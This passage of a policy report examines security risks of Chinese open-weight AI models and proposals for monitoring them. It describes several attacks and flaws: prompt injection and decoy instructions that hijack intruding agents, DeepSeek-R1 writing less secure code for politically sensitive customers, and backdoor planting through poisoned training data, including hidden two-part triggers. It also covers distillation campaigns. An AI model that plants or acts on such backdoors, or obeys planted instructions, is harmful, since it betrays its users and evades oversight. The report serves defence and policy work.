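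The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee warn in a joint report that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products. Composer 2 shows how this can happen without a plan to hide the model's origin. Anysphere didn't mention Kimi, a Chinese model, when it announced Composer 2 in March 2026. Within hours, a developer who posts as Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a program that recorded it and found an internal model name containing "kimi-k2p5". Anysphere confirmed the connection the same day, and a co-founder called the omission a mistake.

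Fynn succeeded because Anysphere had left an accurate label on the model and had not blocked this kind of recording, although it had done so for the previous version. It soon blocked it there too. Without the label, outsiders would have had to infer the model's origin from its behaviour, which is much harder. Further training changes how a model writes, and its answer when asked who made it depends on its training. Someone with both sets of weights could compare them, but Cursor's customers see only the output.

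However, several companies already knew they were using Chinese models. Willison (2026) reproduces a statement in which Moonshot said that Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks AI, an American hosting company, under an authorised commercial partnership. When Congress asked, DoorDash could say how many Chinese model families it used. Companies usually know which models they chose, so asking them may be enough to find out.

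The question gets harder to answer when the model comes through suppliers. Suppose a bank buys a customer-service tool, and the tool's vendor had bought one component from another firm that built it on a renamed Qwen. Nobody at the bank chose a Chinese model, and there is no invoice for the model because it was a free download. The Trump administration has considered requiring companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, but the bank could only disclose what its suppliers had told it.

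A company that downloads a Chinese model has to trust whoever uploaded that copy as well as the original developer, because anyone who handles the weights can alter them. The committees report that extra training costing an estimated $4,400 cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest open-weight model from roughly 95% to between 3 and 6%. Someone could make a less visible change and upload the result as a compressed copy.

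### Weak resistance to planted instructions

Weak resistance to hijacking is the best-documented flaw a company might import. CAISI found large weaknesses in DeepSeek's 2025 models and much better resistance in GLM-5.2. Those results don't transfer to Airbnb's customised Qwen or to Composer 2, which need their own tests because both the base model and the later training affect how easily a model follows planted instructions.

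The damage a hijacked model can do depends on what the company lets it access. Guests and hosts write much of the text that Airbnb's models read, so anyone with an account could try to plant an instruction. If the model only writes summaries, the likely result is a misleading summary. A programming agent that can run commands on an engineer's computer is far more dangerous. Rescorla says the current best practice is to assume the model will misbehave and limit what it could break, which is sound advice for American models too.

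### DeepSeek's code and political words

Even without an attacker, a model can endanger its user by writing insecure software. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (CrowdStrike, 2025) tests whether politics affected how often DeepSeek-R1 did this.

The researchers ran the full R1 model themselves, so no filter on DeepSeek's servers could interfere. They wrote 50 programming tasks and put a short description of the customer before each, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". The descriptions had nothing to do with the tasks. Each task had 121 versions, including one with no description, and R1 answered each version five times, for 30,250 answers in total. Another AI model rated how vulnerable each program was on a scale from 1 to 5. It identified the vulnerable programs with 91% accuracy on a sample of 85 that a person had also rated.

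With no description of the customer, 19% of R1's programs were vulnerable, compared with 27.2% when the customer was described as an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is closer to 43%, or about eight more vulnerable programs in every hundred.

That single comparison is weaker than it looks. Fifty tasks answered five times each give 250 programs, so 27.2% is 68 programs. If the base rate also comes from 250 programs, the difference is about 20 programs. Among 120 such comparisons, one or two would show an increase that large by chance, and CrowdStrike doesn't explain how it allowed for this. The broader pattern is more convincing. The words CrowdStrike names as making code significantly less secure are Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, and these are unlikely to have come up together by chance.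 Errors by the AI judge probably don't explain the pattern either, unless it judged programs that mentioned these terms more harshly.

R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost never refused. In some of these cases, R1 wrote a full plan for the program in its reasoning but answered with a one-line refusal. In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked for a website for a Uyghur community. R1 produced a working site with a sign-up form and an administrator's page, but the site never checked who was logged in, so a stranger could open everything. A website for football fans also had flaws, but much milder ones.

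CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write bad code for these groups. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training the model to comply may have taught it to associate certain names with something bad. Researchers have seen such spillover before, called emergent misalignment, in models that behaved badly across many subjects after training on a narrow one. The size of the effect fits this explanation, since someone trying to sabotage Tibetan factories would presumably aim for more than eight extra faulty programs in a hundred.

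For most American companies, the 19% of R1's programs that were vulnerable without any mention of Tibet matters more than the 27% that were vulnerable with one. A delivery app's engineers rarely have a reason to mention Tibet to their programming tool, and they would have to check R1's code anyway. A human rights organisation has more reason to avoid the model. R1 is also old by now, and its results are weak evidence about Qwen or Kimi.

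The experiment also shows why "Chinese model" is hard to define. CrowdStrike tested a smaller version of R1 that DeepSeek had made by training Meta's Llama, an American model, on R1's answers. This version showed much the same bias, often more strongly, but it could be classified as American based on where its original weights came from.

### How somebody plants a backdoor

A deliberate backdoor would work much like the pattern CrowdStrike found, except that someone would choose the trigger and the behaviour. The usual method is to slip examples into the training data that pair the trigger with the unwanted behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The larger models were trained on far more text, but the number of malicious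 documents needed hardly changed.

Outsiders can tamper with a model by planting text in the public data it is trained on. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code collections that DeepSeek then used to train R1. According to Banerjee and Aarne, this let users get past the finished model's safeguards. An American developer that trains on the same public code is exposed to the same attack. In the main scenario Banerjee and Aarne use to explain the danger, Chinese spies poison an American programming model.

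It still matters who trained a model, because a malicious developer would have a much easier job than Pliny. It controls all the training data and can test whether the backdoor works before release.

### Poison that works better diluted

One way to catch poisoned data is to train a small model on a suspicious batch and see whether it learns anything bad. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where this test gives the wrong answer.

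Researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, each for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained on them never answered in German, even when the prompt mentioned Michael. Earlier work had shown that a model can pass on a trait through data that shows no sign of it, provided the learner started from the same weights.

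Then the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists, which the same model had written for other users without the German instruction. The student now answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when answering the comparison prompts. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for just as long still produced no German, so extra training doesn't explain the change.

The model's tendency to speak German may work like a sum, *a* + *b*, where *a* comes from the task of listing numbers and *b* comes from the name Michael. Every poisoned example has both, so training on these alone just has to raise the total, and it tends to do so through *a*. The model then doesn't speak German when Michael asks for a short story, because no numbers are involved. The clean examples have the task without Michael or German, so they push *a* towards zero. Training then has to raise *b* to fit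 the poisoned examples, and the name becomes a trigger.

The effect also appeared with harmful behaviour, though more weakly. The researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating on graded tasks, each with an instruction that more or less invited the cheating. Training on these examples alone had little effect. When clean examples made up 80% of the data, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 6.7% to 15.7% with the instruction present and didn't change without it.

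An auditor who tested only the poisoned lists would therefore pass them, and the backdoor would appear when somebody mixed them with clean data. The models were small, and the effect isn't universal, since one of them learned to speak German from a larger poisoned set with no clean data. Clarke and colleagues mixed poisoned and clean data in a single round of training, so they didn't show that a company could activate a dormant backdoor in a downloaded model by training it on the company's own clean records.

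### Whether anyone has found one

As of December 2026, nobody has publicly shown that a Chinese developer deliberately planted a backdoor in a model it released. The one documented case is the work of Pliny, an outsider who wanted to expose the weakness. The committees also word their finding cautiously, saying that the models' behaviour can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

Not having found a backdoor is only mildly reassuring, because a test reveals one only if it happens to include the trigger. CrowdStrike could find its effect because, as it admits, political biases are fairly easy to anticipate, but a spy would pick a trigger nobody would guess. Banerjee and Aarne describe triggers with two parts, such as signs of an American codebase together with a particular company's name. If each part appeared independently in one test prompt in a thousand, both would appear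 together in one in a million. Extra training by the company that adopts the model may not remove such a backdoor, since the company's own examples would probably never contain the trigger.

Defenders of open models rightly reply that anyone can inspect the weights. Whoever holds a copy can run as many tests as they can afford, read the model's reasoning as CrowdStrike did, and study its inner workings. Customers of closed American models can do much less of this. But Banerjee and Aarne consider methods for spotting malicious patterns in the weights significantly underdeveloped, and outsiders can't audit the training data if the developer publishes only the weights.

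It is often easier to check what a model does. If a backdoor makes a programming model write faulty code, the fault appears in the code, where a reviewer or scanning tool may catch it. A subtle fault may still get through, but the same review also catches accidental errors in code written by American models.

### Turning the weakness on an intruder

It is hard to make a model ignore planted instructions, which is a problem for Airbnb but can help a company defend itself against an AI agent that has entered its network. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) demonstrated this with a defence called Mantis.

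Mantis sets up decoys on the network, such as a file server that seems open to anyone. When an agent connects, the reply includes instructions that the agent reads but a person at a screen wouldn't see. Some send the agent into an endless maze of fake folders, which uses up its owner's computing budget. Others get it to run a command that gives the defender access to the attacker's machine. Mantis worked in more than 95% of the tests against the models of the time. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) added similar tricks, including false credentials that reveal the intruder when it uses them.

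The 2024 success rate is probably out of date. GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack in CAISI's tests, so an old phrase copied from a paper would probably not work. Attacks written for a particular model tend to work better, though, and in this case open weights help the defender. A security team can download the same model the attackers use and search for phrases that derail it, in private and for as long as it likes. An attacker's private copy also stays the same until the attacker changes it.

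Attackers can change the model or switch to another, as the person behind the South Korean bank attacks could easily have done. Baits may also mislead a company's own agents if they read them. Breaking into the attacker's machine is illegal in many countries, and the machine may belong to an innocent firm whose server the attacker has taken over. Stalling an agent or raising an alarm avoids the legal problem and still gives the defenders time.

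### Are Chinese models the new Huawei?

The chairmen compare Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. The House intelligence committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Years later Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it. The chairmen tell a similar story about drones from the Chinese company DJI, and conclude that the response came far too late despite early warnings.

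The comparison with Huawei explains well why companies buy Chinese technology. Airbnb called Qwen "fast and cheap", and rural phone companies would have given roughly the same reasons for buying Huawei antennas. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, says in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) that companies and utilities will always overlook security in pursuit of a lower initial cost. "Always" is too strong, since Airbnb and DoorDash did arrange American hosting, but neither company's choice suggests that national security came first.

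The comparison works less well for removal, because replacing a model doesn't require physical work on towers. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, and that it could switch away from most of its other uses almost immediately. That is expensive for DoorDash, but a much smaller task than a national programme lasting years. Companies also replace models often anyway, because better ones keep appearing.

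Network equipment also needs updates and support after the sale, which can give its maker continuing access. But an Alibaba model downloaded to an American server needs nothing from Alibaba, and the company can't switch it off.

Any leverage Beijing has would come from future models. The chairmen quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", so at least some people in China see dependence as a goal. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. A company that was cut off would keep the version it had but fall behind while it switched to another model. The harm would depend on whether a good American or European open-weight model existed by then, and Meta, Nvidia and the startup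 Thinking Machines all offered one by November 2026.

In one respect, the problem is harder than the Huawei comparison suggests. An inspector can physically locate an antenna, but nobody can currently list the American products that contain an adapted Chinese model under another name. If someone discovered a backdoor in Qwen tomorrow, many of the affected companies would have no way of knowing they were exposed.

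## What public testing misses: unreleased models and copied capabilities

CAISI and UK AISI can test a Chinese model only after its developer lets outsiders use it. By then, the developer may be training a stronger one. Armies and criminals can also train a downloaded copy further in private, and they have no reason to tell the testers.

### How far a private version can differ

GLM-5.3 illustrates how much testers can miss. Z.ai made it by training GLM-5.2 further, and the ExploitBench score more than doubled in the two months between the announcements. When CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, Z.ai was presumably already training GLM-5.3, which it announced four weeks later.

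The Chinese military could do the same without Z.ai's help, and it could add material that no company has, such as records of its own break-ins. Foreign testers can't examine the resulting model, but they could train their own copy to write exploits and measure how much it improves.

Testers can also misjudge a model even when they have the right weights, as Japan's AI Safety Institute at first did with GLM-5.3. A spy agency with good engineers might run the same model in a better program and find further gains that no public tester has looked for.

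### The September advisory

American companies may get an early view of some unreleased Chinese models, because Chinese developers allegedly use American models to train them. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (8 September 2026), the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI formally accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies call this the core of the companies' development strategy and think the Chinese government likely knows about it.

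Some details in the agencies' account look careless. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, long after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, though the release dates still wouldn't fit the period they give. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that anyone can download, so Moonshot wouldn't have needed a fake account to use it.

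### How the copying works

In the simplest kind of distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many tasks, saves the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. The stronger model can also remove errors from training data or grade the weaker model's attempts during training, according to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). Copiers especially want a model's reasoning, the step-by-step working it produces before it answers. American developers often hide this reasoning, so copiers try to trick the model into writing it out. Anthropic reports that one lab sent more than 12,000 requests, each testing a different technique, then used the few techniques that worked in a larger campaign.

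Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so copiers there send their requests through resellers known as transfer stations. A transfer station opens thousands of accounts, often with false identities or stolen cards, and passes its customers' requests through them. When Anthropic bans one account, another replaces it. Many customers only want help with translation or programming, which makes the copying harder to detect. Copiers also spread their requests across several cloud companies, so each company sees only some of them.

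A transfer station can disguise a user's identity and location, but it has to pass on the request itself. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst. One such prompt looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, suggest that somebody is collecting training data. The agencies also advise companies to look for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits.

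In February 2026, Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It later attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba.

Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's, in one case almost 300,000 requests over ten days. A tester who reaches a model through its developer's service therefore can't be sure which model is answering. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July while Moonshot was still hosting it. There is no sign that Claude answered any of their requests, but running downloaded weights would rule out that possibility.

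### What the accused and the sceptics reply

Beijing had already rejected similar accusations about Kimi K3 in July. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce said in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) that the United States had no actual evidence and was applying a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models. After the advisory, the ministry said the charge had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited China's progress to "technological self-reliance", the Associated Press (2026) reported.

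In July the Commerce Ministry also argued that Chinese models appear too soon after the American ones for copying to explain them. But developers can use copied answers near the end of training, and Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

On 24 July, Nvidia published a letter with Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face asking policymakers not to confuse distillation, an ordinary development method, with unauthorised data collection (Caixin Global, *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds*, 2026). These American companies have commercial reasons to say this, but they are right about the method. Toner (2026) told the Senate that big AI companies routinely distil their own models, and that Google makes its cheap Gemini Flash models this way. The agencies accept this too, but they object to the scale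 of the copying and to companies evading the rules on who may use the American models.

CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that American AI companies face lawsuits for allegedly training on copyrighted work. That weakens their moral position, but it is not evidence for or against the alleged distillation.

The numbers come from the companies that say they were copied. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American policy institute SCSP, calls them allegations that nobody has independently verified. The advisory gives them some support, but Caixin Global reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had championed the investigation, so the agencies may have relied partly on the same records.

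### How much of Chinese progress it explains

Nobody can directly measure how much copied data improves a Chinese model's capabilities. CNAS explains that a researcher would have to train the same model twice, with and without the copied data, and outsiders have neither the original training data nor the hundreds of millions of dollars this would require. Test scores are also inconclusive. Chinese models do better in science and software than in abstract reasoning, which could mean that those skills are easier to copy or that Chinese developers care more about them.

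CNAS still considers distillation very important, partly because of its volume. It cites Lambert's estimate that the 16 million exchanges from February contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, and compares this with the roughly 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples that DeepSeek used to train R1. But only about 150,000 of those exchanges were DeepSeek's. If they were average in length, they contained 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, fewer than R1's worked examples. The comparison is much stronger for MiniMax, which accounted for 13 million exchanges.

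Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) uses published examples to estimate the effect of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8%. A version with 1.5 billion parameters solved only 28.9%. Epoch AI notes that imitation can't replace the stage of training in which a model learns from its own trial and error. It guesses, with low confidence, that distillation cuts a tenfold disadvantage in computing power severalfold but doesn't eliminate it.

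Copying explains less of Chinese models' hacking ability than of their other abilities. *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Z.ai had copied billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026. Yet GLM-5.3 scored well above both models on ExploitBench in CAISI's tests, though the figures may not be directly comparable.

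A model that writes exploits better than the models it copied must have learned part of the skill elsewhere. Z.ai could have copied a stronger model without anyone noticing, but Anthropic says it saw no attempts to distil Mythos. The practice environments that Z.ai built for security work are a more likely source. In April the White House claimed that models made by unauthorised distillation don't match the full performance of the originals. Lebovic (2026) disputed this in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, citing GLM-5.1's hacking ability. GLM-5.3 is a stronger example. Copied reasoning may still have given Z.ai a better model to start from.

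### Whether copying predicts a model's skills

The MiniMax campaign is the strongest evidence for treating distillation as a warning sign. Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and saw that the company was targeting programming and tool use. An analyst could have predicted that MiniMax's next model would be better at both.

That forecast wouldn't have been very useful, because nearly every developer wants better programming and tool use. Hacking ability is also hard to predict from what developers copy. The agencies' lists of copied skills for DeepSeek and Moonshot include legal work, creative writing, software engineering and mathematics, but not hacking. Anthropic's own research suggests that a distilled model can gain dangerous hacking ability even when the copied exchanges hardly mention the subject, because better reasoning helps with almost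 everything. An analyst watching for questions about exploits might therefore see none, even if the model gains that ability.

Copying is a better guide to timing. A sudden rise in traffic suggests that a developer is preparing a model, and the American model it copies roughly indicates the level it hopes to reach. But the agencies want American companies to block copying or subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. If that works, the copiers will probably look for routes that are harder to detect, and the warning sign will disappear. The altered answers could also end up in Chinese models that American companies such as Airbnb then download.

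### If China stops publishing weights

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of a model through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and it offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. The Commerce Ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse.

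The draft therefore doesn't ban open-weight models, and it can't recall the ones people already have. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, after the proposal. But requiring a licence, even a simplified one, would let Beijing hold back a particular model. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that, until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. Beijing has also reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models, and Epoch AI saw signs in April that Alibaba was voluntarily moving towards closed releases.

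If the best Chinese models became available only through their developers' services, foreign testers could still ask them questions. But the developer would see the test questions and could add filters, change the model during testing or close the testers' accounts. The testers couldn't train away the refusals or study the weights for a backdoor. If Beijing closed the services to foreigners, testers would have only indirect evidence.

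Partial restrictions might mislead people more than a complete stop. Suppose Beijing let developers publish ordinary models but held back those that were best at hacking. CAISI and UK AISI would keep testing new Chinese releases, and the capability lag would seem to grow, while the Chinese security services used models that nobody abroad had seen. A developer alone can produce the same effect. Moonshot says it removed hacking data from K3.1 Pro before publishing the model, but outsiders don't know whether it kept a version that includes the data.

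Restrictions would also stop criminals from downloading the newest Chinese models and running them in private. The tests would therefore become less informative mainly about state hackers, and the threat from other attackers might grow more slowly.

### Other evidence about unreleased models

Computing power is probably the best public guide to a developer's general level of capability. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined. If a Chinese developer suddenly got far more chips, outsiders could reasonably expect a stronger model. But comparable models can take very different amounts of computing to train. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the computing that OpenAI used for o1, a comparable model. Chips are also hard to count, because smuggled ones don't appear in trade statistics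 and rented ones may be in another country. Even an accurate count wouldn't show whether a developer is training its model to write exploits.

Job advertisements can be more specific. A developer that recruits exploit writers may be planning to teach its model to write exploits, but it may only want to protect its own servers. Hiring would have given little warning of GLM-5.3, because Z.ai used AI agents to build its practice environments.

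Researchers also describe some military work openly. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patent applications and found that several institutions linked to the military had used American models' outputs to train systems for defence, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026). Such documents are good evidence of researchers' interests and the methods they have tried, but weaker evidence of what the military can do now, because a patent application need not describe something that works and people doing the most sensitive work are unlikely to publish it.

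Procurement notices show what the Chinese military wants to buy. Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* cites a study of over 9,000 of its requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, which found that it wanted AI for purposes including hacking, surveillance and choosing targets. A notice can also name a model, and one from July 2026 listed DeepSeek as a requirement for a cyber range. But notices don't show whether a supplier delivered a working system or how well that system attacks.

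Only secret intelligence is likely to reveal how an unreleased model performs. An informant at a developer might pass on internal test scores, or an agency might intercept them. But the informant could be wrong or lying, and officials can rarely publish the evidence without exposing how they got it. Businesses then have to take the conclusion on trust, as with the House committees' claim about a channel between Zhipu and a military hacking unit. Spying also intensifies the rivalry, as China's reaction to the reported CIA unit showed.

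AI companies can use their own records to detect some of what public testing misses. Anthropic says it traced some of the accounts used to copy Claude's capabilities to specific DeepSeek researchers. But it can do this only while those researchers use Claude, and only if the transfer stations that relay their requests leave enough traces.

In June 2026, all this evidence might have supported a forecast that Z.ai's next model would be better at software work, but hardly that its exploit-writing score would more than double in two months. The ability grew faster than even Z.ai expected, though the company had the training data, the test results and the model itself.

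## Proposals for a standing monitoring programme

If Z.ai couldn't predict how quickly GLM-5.3 would learn to write exploits, outsiders can only learn what each new model can do by testing it when it appears. CAISI has done this since 2025, but on no fixed schedule. It published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, which was better at attacks. Researchers and members of Congress have proposed ways to make the testing faster and more regular, and to get the results to people who can use them.

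### The NTIA's advice in 2024

Proposals to monitor open-weight models predate the alarm about DeepSeek. In 2024 the Biden administration had the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, study whether the government should restrict such models. The NTIA advised against restrictions for the time being. It recommended that the government collect evidence about the models' risks, compare it with agreed warning signs, and restrict models only if the evidence showed a need. The advice applied to open-weight models from any country.

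The *Public Safety* chapter of the NTIA study assesses the models by their marginal risk, the harm that published weights add to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and free attack tools. The NTIA found the marginal risk of hacking unclear. It expected the largest increase in phishing and similar deception, and thought that hackers might not change methods that already worked. It did not consider refusals a reliable safeguard, since researchers had removed them from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200.

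Criminals and spies were using AI agents within two years, so the guess about hackers now looks wrong. The advice to make any restriction depend on evidence has held up better, and following it requires someone to gather that evidence.

### What *Red Lines* recommends

The most detailed plan comes from *Red Lines*, the CNAS report of June 2026. Its author, Daniel Remler, used to work on AI policy at the State Department. He makes six recommendations:

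| Who acts | Task | Deadline or money |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department (CAISI) | Assess every major Chinese release | Public results within 72 hours, classified ones within 96; $10–20 million a year |
| CISA | Issue alerts about Chinese models and set up a centre where AI companies share information on threats | $10–15 million to start |
| Commerce Department (NIST) | Write testing guidelines for American companies that host Chinese models | Companies publish results before they offer a model |
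| Energy Department | Run classified attack tests at the national laboratories | Uses computers from the existing Genesis Mission |
| State Department | Meet monthly with nine allies, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | Three joint projects within four months; disband after a year without results |
| Commerce Department | Report on China's AI industry | Twice a year |

Remler says NIST's founding statute already allows the rapid assessments, although only a formal order from the commerce secretary would make the 72-hour deadline binding. Congress would have to provide most of the money.

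He wants testers to measure absolute risk, meaning what a Chinese model can do, however far it trails American ones. A water company needs this measure because it has to know whether an attacker with the model can get into its network, even if an American model could do the same. The NTIA's measure, marginal risk, is more useful to a legislator considering a ban, since attackers may lose very little from the ban if Grok or gpt-oss can do the job. To inform both decisions, a monitoring office would have to report both absolute and marginal risk.

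Remler warned that a model unable to carry out an attack by itself in early 2026 might be able to by the end of the year. A month after his warning, Kimi K3 completed an attack on a simulated network. He also complained that UK AISI had never mentioned a Chinese model in its publications, which it first did in July.

### Finding out where the models run

The House committees' November report contains 12 recommendations, which the House Homeland Security Committee groups under five aims: building an American alternative, knowing what is running, sharing threat information and strengthening defences, punishing illicit copying, and setting lasting rules with allies.

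Some of Smalley's proposals overlap with Remler's, such as the systematic evaluation of Chinese models. The most useful addition is a way to trace models. Smalley proposes a standard for recording a model's origin and an "AI bill of materials", which lists the models and other AI components inside a product. Without such lists, a bank that doesn't know it uses Qwen can't tell that a warning about a flaw in Qwen applies to it.

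The chairmen also want to bar Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. Bot Mutiny notes a narrow waiver process for the federal ban. The committees can't impose any of this themselves. It would take an act of Congress or a decision by the administration.

### What the government has adopted

Congress has already given NIST $10 million for the 2026 financial year to evaluate the capabilities and vulnerabilities of China's leading models and estimate the gap with American ones, according to The Star's *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China’s AI capabilities* (2026). That amount is the low end of the annual funding range Remler wants.

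The House Select Committee on the CCP announced in October that the Department of Homeland Security had also banned DeepSeek from the computer systems of all federal civilian agencies (*DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems*, 2026). The No Adversarial AI Act would extend the ban to AI from every country the government treats as an adversary. MeriTalk reports that agencies could still use such a model with approval from Congress and the White House budget office. Congress had not passed the bill before the DeepSeek order, and the bill will lapse if it is still unfinished when this Congress ends in January 2027.

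Other measures are at an earlier stage. One bill would require the Commerce Department to report on Chinese AI every year, and another would require a State Department review. A third, which moved forward in September, would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The Treasury and the White House science office have discussed making companies disclose their use of Chinese models, but it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule, according to Reuters's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

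President Trump's "AI Force" could take on some of the monitoring, but it is not yet clear what it would be. Trump announced it on 19 September 2026 and compared it to the Space Force. The White House did not immediately answer when reporters asked whether it would be military or civilian, according to Political Wire's *Trump to Form ‘AI Force’* (2026). Graham (2026), in *Trump floats ‘AI Force’ to boost industry*, quotes Trump's promise to help AI grow and "watch over it" while "looking for BAD". That could include hostile foreign models, but he did not mention any legal authority, budget or testing staff. The Space Force needed an act of Congress, which came about 18 months after Trump first ordered its creation. On the same timetable, the AI Force would start in spring 2028.

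### The steps of a working programme

Together, the proposals contain most of what a permanent programme needs. The first step is to choose which models to test. Remler proposes testing every major release from Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu (Z.ai), with the Commerce Department naming the models in advance. This is a sensible start, but the South Korean attacker relied on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a variant that testers might not have counted as a major release, and also used the American Grok. Testers should therefore also run a quick automatic check on any model that many people download or that investigators find in an attack, whatever country it comes from.

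Next, the testers should download the weights on the day of release and record a digital fingerprint, so that they can later tell whether another copy is identical. In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) expects that China's most powerful models won't remain free to download. If that happens, testers would have to rely on the developer's own service.

The tests should cover two versions of each model. Companies may build on the original, and Remler's minimum list of hijacking, jailbreak and censorship tests suits their needs well. To find out what an attacker could do, testers should train the refusals out of a second copy and run it in several agent programs, including free attack tools such as ARTEX. They should report the best result they get, because an attacker will also keep whatever works.

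Testers also need enough attempts to make a failure informative. A model that succeeds in 10% of its attacks still has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row. Testers would need 29 straight failures to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 10%. At about $42 a run, the price of Kimi K3.1 Pro's successful attacks in December, 29 runs would cost about $1,200.

No number of tests can rule out a backdoor, so the search for hidden behaviour is never complete. A team could give the model the same programming tasks for many imaginary customers, as CrowdStrike did with DeepSeek, and include American agencies, utilities and weapons makers among them. It should publish how many kinds of trigger it tried, so that people don't take a lack of findings as proof that the model is safe.

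Test results have to be compared with real attacks, and the current system is weakest at this. CAISI's tests gave little reason to worry about DeepSeek's V4 series, yet attackers used a model from that series for most of the South Korean campaign that CrowdStrike examined. Remler's information-sharing centre would collect traces of AI-driven attacks from American developers and combine them with test results to learn which models attackers find useful. He wants the Justice Department to assure the companies that they won't break competition law by taking part. Developers have no records from copies that people run privately, so the centre would also need logs from victims.

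CISA would turn the findings into warnings. In September, it published an advisory with the NSA and the FBI about Chinese AI developers, but the main aim was to help American AI companies catch people copying their models. A warning for a water company would have to identify which of the company's software the new model can attack and what to disconnect if there is no fix.

Finally, CAISI would have to test old models again whenever somebody publishes a better agent program or a more dangerous version of the weights.

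### One model over sixteen weeks

Suppose a Chinese developer publishes a model tomorrow that hacks as well as a closed American model from four months ago. That is a short lag. Mahmood (2026), testifying to the House select committee on China, cited an average of seven months since 2023 for Chinese models' general ability. If all the proposed bodies existed, they could divide the work like this:

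| Weeks | Body | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | CAISI | Saves the weights, reproduces the developer's own scores, publishes a preliminary assessment on day 3 and gives other agencies the classified part on day 4 |
| 2–4 | CAISI and UK AISI | Remove the refusals, run full network attacks and try different agent programs |
| 3–5 | CISA | Warns the owners of exposed software, then publishes advice on what to repair first |
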